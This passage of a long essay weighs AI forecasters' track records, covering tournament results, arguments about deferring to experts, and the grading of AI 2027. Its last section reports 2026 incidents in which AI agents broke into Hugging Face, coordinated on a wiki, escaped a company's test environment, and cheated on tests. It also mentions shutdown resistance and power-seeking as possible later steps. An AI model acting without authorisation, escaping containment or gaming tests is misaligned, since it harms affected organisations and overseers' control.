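| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
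| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four outcomes were not independent, since all of them depended on how quickly language models would improve. If they had been, the ratios would have multiplied to about 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, they count as about 1.2 forecasts, and the ratio falls to between 3 and 4, which still counts in the experts' favour.

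The experts' advantage in forecasting AI did not extend to green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The hydrogen forecasts are a reason to doubt that the AI results show specialists forecast better in general.

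Superforecasters also had trouble with AI outside this tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which several kinds of forecaster predicted benchmark scores. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over very well to AI, even over a year or two.

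Accuracy on near questions may carry over better to the question of extinction. One reader of the tournament's results argued that an AI could wipe out humanity only by defeating people in some kind of struggle, so the forecast is partly geopolitical, and people who build language models have no special insight into that part. Others replied that forecasters of wars can look up how often wars happen, while nobody has a comparable set of past cases for AI. Both arguments seem right, so neither the forecasters nor the AI experts had all the relevant skills.

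### A correlation close to zero

The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low estimates of the danger. The Institute concluded that, so far, short-run accuracy gives only limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

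That result should stop anyone from saying that "the best forecasters" are on their side about extinction. It is much weaker evidence that near-term skill is irrelevant. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so a participant could earn a good score by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. The participants were also a selected group. Selection hides correlations, in the way that height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players because all of them are tall. If accuracy and some belief have a correlation of ρ in the wider population, and the selected group has only u times the usual spread in accuracy, the correlation within the group is

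ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

With ρ = 0.4 and u = 0.5, that is 0.21. A score on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which might lower the correlation to 0.13. Among 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a correlation of this size could easily have gone undetected in the tournament.

A more basic problem is that the study compares forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are true. Even if the best short-run forecasters had all put the risk at 0.1%, we would still need a reason to think that whatever made them good at two-year questions also works over eighty years.

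The participants most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes can do little to show which group forecasts better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is further off. That may be true of both camps. But even without this bias, warners who tie the danger to AI more capable than people would have no reason to disagree with a sceptic about next year.

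Karger and colleagues have one more piece of evidence against the strong believers, who overestimated how worried the other participants were. More generally, the participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. The Institute is testing this kind of accuracy as an early sign of who is reliable over the long run. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so this measure favors those whose own views are near the middle, whether or not the middle is right.

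Estimates of very small risks can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds. An Institute employee thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less. That is likely, but nobody has measured how much less.

### The expert panel since 2025

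In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that repeatedly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It can correct one weakness of the tournament, because its questions are about AI and the answers to some of them, such as how long a task AI systems will be able to complete on METR's tests, can be checked soon.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much less progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying superintelligence was imminent. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. "Experts expect" is therefore a poor summary of the panel, and a critic who later judges the panel by its median forecast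 will be judging a view that many members never held.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct part of its first report. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, but the report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities of each outcome. The Institute revised the wording after outside criticism, which readers discussed under its *Introducing LEAP*. The distinction matters when scoring the forecasts, because a panellist can be right about AI progress and wrong about how the panel will judge it.

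In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outdoes a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given AGI only about a 20% chance by 2050, less than half the experts' figure at the time. The comparison is rough because the people and definitions differ, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do.

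The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he has said so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favor of the experts. If he hasn't, it will be 1.09 to 1 in favor of the superforecasters. The 2030 results will also show whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions do well again over eight years, which would be the first real measurement of how far ahead forecasting skill extends.

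### Fast progress and a changed world

Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world when he asks where the growth and job losses are. He adds that the success of the first prediction makes the lack of disruption more puzzling, since machines can now do so many things that people said they never would.

His distinction is sound, and it applies even more to extinction, which is further from a benchmark score than job losses are. But fast progress is a premise of most arguments for AI risk, so a person who was right about progress was right about part of the argument.

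How much that part is worth depends on the listener. Let C be the arrival of very capable AI by some date, and suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if it arrives. Then

chance of catastrophe = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C).

Someone who gave C a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 5% chance if C happened, put the overall risk at 0.5%. If they become certain of C, their estimate rises tenfold to 5%. Someone who gave C an 80% chance, and catastrophe the same 5% chance if C happened, goes only from 4% to 5%. Becoming convinced about progress can multiply the estimate by at most 1/P(C), where P(C) is the chance the person originally gave C. Warners who were right about progress have therefore earned a good deal of attention from progress sceptics, but almost none from danger sceptics like Kaplan.

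The tournament provides a rough check. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. That is more than four times their unconditional figure in the same survey (0.225%) and nearly three times their tournament forecast. It is still only a third of the AI experts' 3%, and the experts would presumably have raised their own figure under the same assumption. One participating superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. If so, the other half would remain even if the experts were right about that.

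Some of this credit also no longer applies. In 2015, someone who wanted to know whether AI would soon write working software had to rely on a forecast, but today they can ask an AI to write some. Since everyone can now see past progress for themselves, a forecaster's record matters only for progress still to come.

A good record on benchmark forecasts is some evidence, though imperfect, of who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that people can expect human-level AI late without expecting benchmarks to improve slowly. They might think, for example, that high test scores will take decades to turn into reliable work. Such a person could forecast every benchmark correctly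 and still disagree with the warners about almost everything else.

The lack of an AI-driven economic transformation so far is also evidence, mainly against people who said it would have happened by now. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of obvious effects on growth or employment by late 2026, and another gave 10%. If there are none, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 (0.90 divided by 0.50) in favour of the second forecaster. The ratio is close to 1 when the second forecaster is compared with a warner who expects AI to speed up AI research first, inside a few companies, while the rest of the economy goes on much as before.

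A sceptic can answer that whatever is holding AI back in ordinary firms would also hold back an AI that tried to seize power. That is a good argument if the obstacle is that AI is unreliable or can't do physical work, but a poor one if the obstacle is that managers, regulators and customers haven't yet agreed to let AI do things. An AI can act without anyone adopting it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

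## Weighing a record against the arguments

If someone could work out whether the obstacles that slow AI down in ordinary firms would also stop an AI from seizing power, they would not need to know whose forecasts had been better. Most people can follow only part of such an argument, and the less they can follow, the more a forecaster's record should matter to them.

### Choosing between experts

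Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five sources of evidence that a layperson with no opinion on a subject can use to choose reasonably between two experts who contradict each other.

- The experts' arguments. A novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman treats that as a sign of knowledge, though he warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are.

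- Agreement from other experts, which adds weight only if they didn't simply copy their opinion from one another.

- Appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and professional accreditation.

- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that nonprofit organisations had sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored.

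- Track records, which he thinks may be "the novice's best source of evidence".

Goldman points out that novices can judge some answers in a field they don't understand, because they may later be able to check a statement that they can't check now. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see for themselves. Similarly, in 2021 it took some knowledge of AI to say anything useful about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, but by August 2025 anyone who read the news could check the forecasts.

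Goldman adds that experts often answer questions with countless possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon, and nobody gets those right by luck. Most forecasts about AI are a yes, a no or a date, which can be right by luck. It therefore takes a long record to show skill, and few people in the debate have one.

He admits that a novice will only occasionally be able to find out two experts' records. But once a few experts have proved themselves, they can vouch for others, and the people they train probably share some of their skill. A layperson could therefore ask the best forecasters of AI progress whom they trust on the dangers of AI. This is reasonable to try, but the answers will partly reflect whom the forecasters already agree with.

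### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that someone who knows the whole argument learns very little more from knowing who is making it. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a claim about rocks without giving reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible.

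The idea is conditional independence. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way, an expert's belief is a clue that good arguments exist, and it stops being useful once the listener has the arguments:

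P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument).

Yudkowsky wrote this about fifteen years before people began arguing over his own track record, so he didn't devise it as a defence. Still, it supports the complaint that critics who bring up his 1999 forecasts are avoiding his arguments. The complaint is fair when the critic offers the record as a rebuttal. It doesn't apply to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which says that it mostly leaves the arguments aside and that people should read them.

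The principle also applies only when the listener understands every step and the argument includes everything that convinced the speaker. One commenter objected that full technical cases are rare, and that published arguments are often a small fraction of what persuaded the writer. Yudkowsky conceded that a better authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, so authority always carries at least a little weight. He also gave global warming as an exception. There are so many relevant observations, he said, that people who try to check them will do even worse than people who try to choose an authority.

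A forecaster's record counts for less as the reader checks more of the argument. Suppose the argument for some danger has four steps. If all four are sound, the danger is 80% likely, and otherwise it is 10% likely. The reader can't check every step, but knows that one forecaster's steps are sound 90% of the time and another's 50%.

| Steps the reader has checked and found sound | Belief if the forecaster has the good record | Belief if the forecaster has the poor record |
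|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 14% |
| Two of four | 67% | 28% |
| All four | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, the good forecaster's two unchecked steps have a 0.9² = 81% chance of both being sound, which gives 0.81 × 80% + 0.19 × 10% = 67%. The poor forecaster's two unchecked steps have a 25% chance, which gives 28%. A reader who has checked every step should ignore the record, but one who has checked half still has good reason to use it. Checking half of the poor forecaster's argument moves the reader much less than halfway from 10% to 80%, because one bad step is enough to make the argument fail.

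The bottom row assumes that the reader never misses a flaw. If the reader instead misses one flaw in five and has approved all four steps, belief should be 74% for the good forecaster and 44% for the poor one. People who think they have checked an argument about AI risk should therefore ask how often they have approved bad arguments before.

But the middle row assumes that the record is strong evidence about the unchecked steps. With AI, those steps tend to be about systems nobody has built, such as what a superhuman AI would want, and a record on benchmarks and revenue is weak evidence about them. If the good record raised the chance that a step is sound only from 65% to 75%, a reader who had checked two steps would give the conclusion a 49% chance instead of 40%.

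### Counting the same evidence twice

Goldman works out what a second opinion is worth. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is

P(X believes | true) / P(X believes | false) × P(Y believes | true, X believes) / P(Y believes | false, X believes).

If Y is X's disciple and believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y only sometimes agrees with X, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

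Suppose X's belief has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves a listener from 10% to 25%. An equally reliable, independent Y who agrees would move the listener to 50%, while someone who merely repeats X's view would leave the listener at 25%. If Y has examined X's reasons, and would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement should move the listener to 33%. So a hundred people who fear AI because they all read the same book, or dismiss the risk because they all follow the same sceptic, add little evidence beyond that one source.

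Screening off is a case of the same formula, with X as the argument and Y as a person's belief in it. If the argument contains everything that convinced that person, they would be just as convinced by it whether or not the conclusion was true, so the second fraction is 1.

A forecaster's record can also rest on the same evidence as an argument. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that very capable AI will arrive soon, and that the rapid progress of recent years has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of it. The reader should move to 50%. If the reader then hears that a warner correctly predicted this progress and multiplies the odds by 4 again, the result is 80%, but the same evidence has been counted twice. The successful prediction can still be weak evidence of the warner's judgement on other steps in the argument, such as how hard it will be to control the AI.

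### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether past failures discredit present beliefs. In 1981 Larry Laudan wrote that for every highly successful past theory we still accept, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones we now reject, such as the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Magnus and Callender put this into numbers in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004). If six out of seven successful theories were false, a successful theory today seems to have only a one in seven chance of being true. This argument is known as the pessimistic induction. People who say "every earlier prediction of doom was false, so this one probably is" are reasoning in a very similar way.

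The usual reply to the pessimistic induction is that it ignores base rates. Lewis argued in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* that even if success is a reliable sign of truth, most successful theories of some period may have been false because nearly all theories of that period were false. Magnus and Callender compare this to a test for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. The test detects every case and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, so about 51 people in 1,000 test positive and only one of them is ill.

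A record of six false alarms for every true one doesn't show how well a warner distinguishes real dangers from harmless ones. It could come from someone who warns about everything, in a world where one feared danger in seven is real. It could also come from someone who catches 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm about 10% of harmless ones, in a world where only one feared danger in 55 is real. If the next danger is of the same kind as the earlier ones, a warning from either has a one in seven chance of being true. But if the listener has separate reasons to think the danger has a 20% chance of being real, a warning from the first should leave that estimate at 20%, while a warning from the second should raise it to 69%.

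Lewis's reply does more to defend the people who give warnings than to show that their warnings are true. Anyone who accepts that real dangers are rare also has to start with a low probability that AI is dangerous, unless something sets AI apart. Defenders of science likewise have to show what sets today's theories apart, and they answer that these come from a population with a higher share of true theories than past ones did. Magnus and Callender think nobody can establish that, because nobody can count all the theories, true and false, that scientists have ever considered. They prefer what they call retail arguments, in which the case for atoms, for example, depends on the evidence about atoms. For AI, that means judging the risk by the evidence about AI. Warnings are easier to count than theories in one way, because those with dates eventually come true or fail.

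Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, discusses another reply, the "turnover fallacy" that Marc Lange described. If a company's ten-seat board has had 240 changes of member in ten years, that doesn't show that most of its members will soon be gone, because nine people may have sat there throughout while one seat changed hands 240 times. Likewise, if nine warners have made one forecast each, all still open, and a tenth has made 240 that failed, then 96% of all 249 forecasts have failed, but that figure is almost no evidence about the other nine warners.

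Saatsi thinks neither reply defeats Laudan, because Laudan was attacking the claim that a theory's success is a reliable sign of its truth, not predicting which theories would fall. A modest version of this argument applies well to AI risk. Many intelligent people found past arguments for catastrophe convincing, so feeling convinced is not a reliable sign that a catastrophe is coming. Showing this requires a fair sample of past alarms, not only the one about coffee. The finding weakens arguments that rely on how persuasive the case for AI doom feels, but it doesn't weaken a step that somebody has verified.

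### Right for the wrong reasons

A record of hits and misses leaves out why the forecaster expected each result, so Luu grades the reasoning too. In November 2024 Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron had apparently relied on an outside firm's estimates of Facebook's users, which Luu considers too inaccurate for the purpose. Zitron also blamed an executive for ruining Google's search engine. Luu points out that even if this were true, Google could have kept growing through YouTube and its cloud business.

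Luu grants that someone with an identical record might have had good reasons that didn't work out, and that someone else could be right every time for bad reasons. Considering the reasons can reverse the verdict on a prediction. For example, a sceptic who thinks chatbots are a fad might predict that an AI company will lose money next year because its customers will leave. The company could lose money even if its customers stay, in which case the prediction would be correct but the reasoning behind it wrong.

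| What happens | Chance if chatbots are a fad | Chance if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses money and customers leave | 55% | 10% |
| The company loses money and customers stay | 5% | 20% |
| The company makes money | 40% | 70% |

The company loses money, but its customers stay. The loss alone counts as a correct prediction, with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the fad theory (60% to 30%). Including the fact that the customers stayed gives a ratio of 4 against the theory (20% to 5%).

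People who warn about AI risk need the same check. Yudkowsky's early judgement that AI would matter enormously came with an expectation of FOOM, a sudden jump in AI capability, and Garfinkel noted that many early arguments for AI risk started from that jump. Slower progress by large companies may be dangerous too, but showing that requires a different argument, and Yudkowsky's being right early about AI's importance doesn't supply one.

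### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics would leave AI extinction forecasts out of policy regardless of who makes them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined how a forecaster could justify such a number to a doubter. They argue that past cases don't help because nothing resembles extinction by AI, and that there is no theory for calculating the risk from AI as there is for asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

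They don't think a good record can justify these judgements. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

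Those totals are large because F and G forecast different events, and most of those events have probabilities well above 1%, where the two always agree. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, about 1,100 forecasts would be enough on the logarithmic score and 800 on the Brier score. Detecting a gross exaggeration takes even fewer forecasts. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, that result favours a rival who said one in a million by about 20 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore too quick to call such errors undetectable. Their other objection still holds, because someone who is careful about 300 rare events of other kinds may still be wrong about AI.

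They accept records for milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, where past skill is evidence of future skill. For extinction they want reasons that a government could explain to the people whose freedom it restricts, which no record can provide. This is a good point about legitimacy, because a minister who bans a product only because a gifted forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10% can't explain to a citizen why the risk is that high.

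Liron Shapira replied in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that the essay misunderstood the basics of Bayesian reasoning. When a later guest told him that nobody could form a starting estimate without comparable past cases, he answered that "you could say that about anything". He is right that a lack of data doesn't excuse anyone from having a belief, but Narayanan and Kapoor had largely conceded this. They objected to using the numbers in policy, not to assigning probabilities to unique events. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, responded to that objection in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that such probabilities can be useful for policy too.

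The most damaging reply is a comment by Aryeh Englander on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil. He asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the size of the risk under different policies, which nobody can do if the risk can't be estimated.

Governments also can't avoid acting on an estimate. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.1%:

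$1 billion / ($10 trillion × 0.1) = 0.1%.

A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the chance were below the break-even point. If estimates range from 0.4% to 3%, the rule is worth having at either end, so nobody needs to settle which estimate is right. If the rule cost $20 billion, it would break even at 2%, and the disagreement would matter. At $100 billion it would break even at 10%, and everyone in that range should reject it. Unreliable estimates are therefore good enough for some decisions but not others. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true chance may be one in a million, far below the range, and that people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. It is reasonable to place the burden there, but doing so doesn't show that the danger is small.

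### Do the people who build AI know best?

When Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, much of the press treated their jobs as a reason to believe them. Prospect objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know the most about its dangers. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the news treats people in the industry as experts and puts the industry's critics in a "sceptics box".

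Building language models gives people relevant knowledge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier advised trusting forecasting specialists over AI experts, because past research found that specialists in a subject forecast worse. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than educated members of the public. But knowledge of how to build models doesn't cover the geopolitical part of an extinction forecast.

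Goldman's question about interests is hard to apply. Coxon had resigned, which usually makes a warning more credible. But according to Prospect, doomers and boosters alike advertise how powerful the industry's products are, so a warning may serve an AI company's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who expect AI to transform the world are the ones who go into AI research, where colleagues reinforce the belief. An insider's alarm is less informative if the insider would have been alarmed anyway. Suppose an unbiased insider would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 3. If there is a one in three chance that the insider would warn either way, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Reassurance is less informative for the same reason when the speaker's employer profits from it, as Meta may have done when Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

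Insiders see models and test results that the public can't, an advantage that no outside argument can replace. Goldman's eclipse example suggests how to test it. An insider who says that unreleased systems are alarming could register a forecast, before release, of what the next model will do in particular safety tests run by an outside laboratory. A sceptical insider could do the same. Once the model is out, anyone can compare the forecasts with the results and learn whether seeing the systems early helps people judge how they behave.

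## Marking the records of warners and sceptics by the same rules

Until insiders and sceptics register forecasts about safety tests, anyone comparing the two sides has to mark whatever predictions each side happened to make. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project are the easiest warners to mark, because they publish dated forecasts and grade them in public. Ed Zitron, Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus are some of the most quoted sceptics.

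Choosing famous people is a poor way to draw a sample, and it favours Kokotajlo, who became famous partly because an early forecast of his did well. A fair judge gives more weight to what such a person predicted after that first success, which in his case is *AI 2027*.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. Both timing errors came from expecting events too late, which is not the mistake people usually accuse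 warners of.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he was marking a colleague's work. A neutral marker would list every claim in the 2021 post and count those that specialists already took for granted. A forecast that specialists shared at the time earns its author little credit, even if it seemed far-fetched to everyone else.

It is debatable whether *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication Astral Codex Ten was presenting it as a fast scenario rather than the team's median. A story with dozens of details will almost certainly get some of them wrong, so marking the whole thing true or false would be pointless.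 The speed of AI progress it described can still be marked, as the team did in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
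| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Right |

For each numerical forecast, the team estimated a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, and the team settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 forecasts individually gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the team preferred the lower figure. Choosing the lower figure when grading its own work earns the team some trust.

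Some of the entries are weaker evidence than they look. The team marked as correct a long passage about how companies train their models, but admitted that it was already true when they published it. One reader objected that they said the race was close without saying who was in front. The team also found an error in a chart they had released with the scenario. Progress on METR's coding tests ran at 66% of the pace in that chart, and at 104% of the pace their model had implied. The published chart is the one that counts, for the same reason that Kurzweil is judged by the dates he first gave.

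The coding test shows that a result can depend heavily on who marks it, even when the forecast is a number. The scenario started from 72% and the team recorded 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, so by its count AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain (2.5 points out of 13). An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, credited the same model with 80%. It also noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, three points short and a month late, and called this remarkably close. The markers probably used different published scores for Opus 4.1, since companies often report a higher score for runs in which a model gets several attempts. The scenario should have specified which kind of score it meant.

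In a survey about 2025, other forecasters expected the best score on the same coding test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI found that forecasters as a whole overestimated AI progress that year. Compared with these forecasters, *AI 2027* looks ordinary on benchmarks and good on revenue.

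In August 2026 the team marked the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The team had removed some older forecasts from the count, including the poor mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and the better ones about computing power. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the average, but anyone who wants one score for the whole record has to put them back.

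In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026, and the leading American company is secure against criminal hackers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* marks both predictions as misses. The biggest error was about how much AI would matter to the public, although the team wonders whether it picked a bad survey to measure that. On the technology, the scenario's account of automated coding in early 2026 was close, and so was its guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind (Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suggests about four, which the team thinks may be too low). The political misses give some support to Mock's complaint that warners can't predict politics.

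Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few graders do.

### Whose date counts

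Kokotajlo's predicted dates have moved both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, AI writes code better than the best humans by March 2027. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relayed an article in The Guardian, reported in its headline that the expert behind a grim forecast had changed his mind. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

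A critic who quotes only Kokotajlo's January forecast and an admirer who quotes only those from April 2025 and November 2026 are both being selective. A scorer has to count every version and weight each by how long he held it. If AI does take over coding in 2027, Kokotajlo will lose some credit for the months when he expected it in 2029.

The November update is the most dramatic entry and the least certain. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as it used to, with AI's own help accounting for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If METR is right, that is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

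METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At the low end, if AI accounts for the same 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR admits that Anthropic's redactions make readers rely on METR's judgement more than they should, as 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The five-month figure is therefore provisional. If it holds up, it will count in favour of the 2025 scenario and against the team's August 2026 forecast.

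The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high by that measure, and he says the gap is growing.

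The curve was about METR-style test tasks, though, and Naam grants that its makers had warned real work might be much harder. He also says that forecasters like them have often been "stunningly accurate". His finding should count heavily against anyone who read the curve as a description of what AI can do in an office, but it shouldn't change the mark for the forecast about test tasks. A record of good benchmark forecasts is worth less if benchmarks are becoming less like real work.

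### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Warners have said for years that AI agents would break rules to reach their goals, and between July and September 2026 several did so in public. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case. Shapira's notes to a podcast episode about that autumn's news also link to a report that OpenAI had confirmed an incident involving agents and a message board on a German wiki, and to a METR official's testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about such incidents.

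The incidents confirm that today's agents sometimes take actions nobody authorised, that many of them can coordinate, and that a leading company's test environment failed to contain them. They don't show whether agents would do the same in ordinary use with the safety controls switched on, which is Kaplan's objection. They also don't show whether agents would resist being shut down, or whether more capable ones would want power and be able to keep it, which are the steps between a break-in and a catastrophe.

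Most of the old warnings didn't say when the predicted event would happen, so a marker can count them as correct now that it has, but how much credit they earn depends on when they were made. Predicting it fifteen years ago was difficult, while anyone who gave the same warning in the spring of 2026 was mostly reporting that models already cheated on tests. Estimating how often agents misbehave would also require counting the runs in which they followed the rules, which is presumably a very large number.

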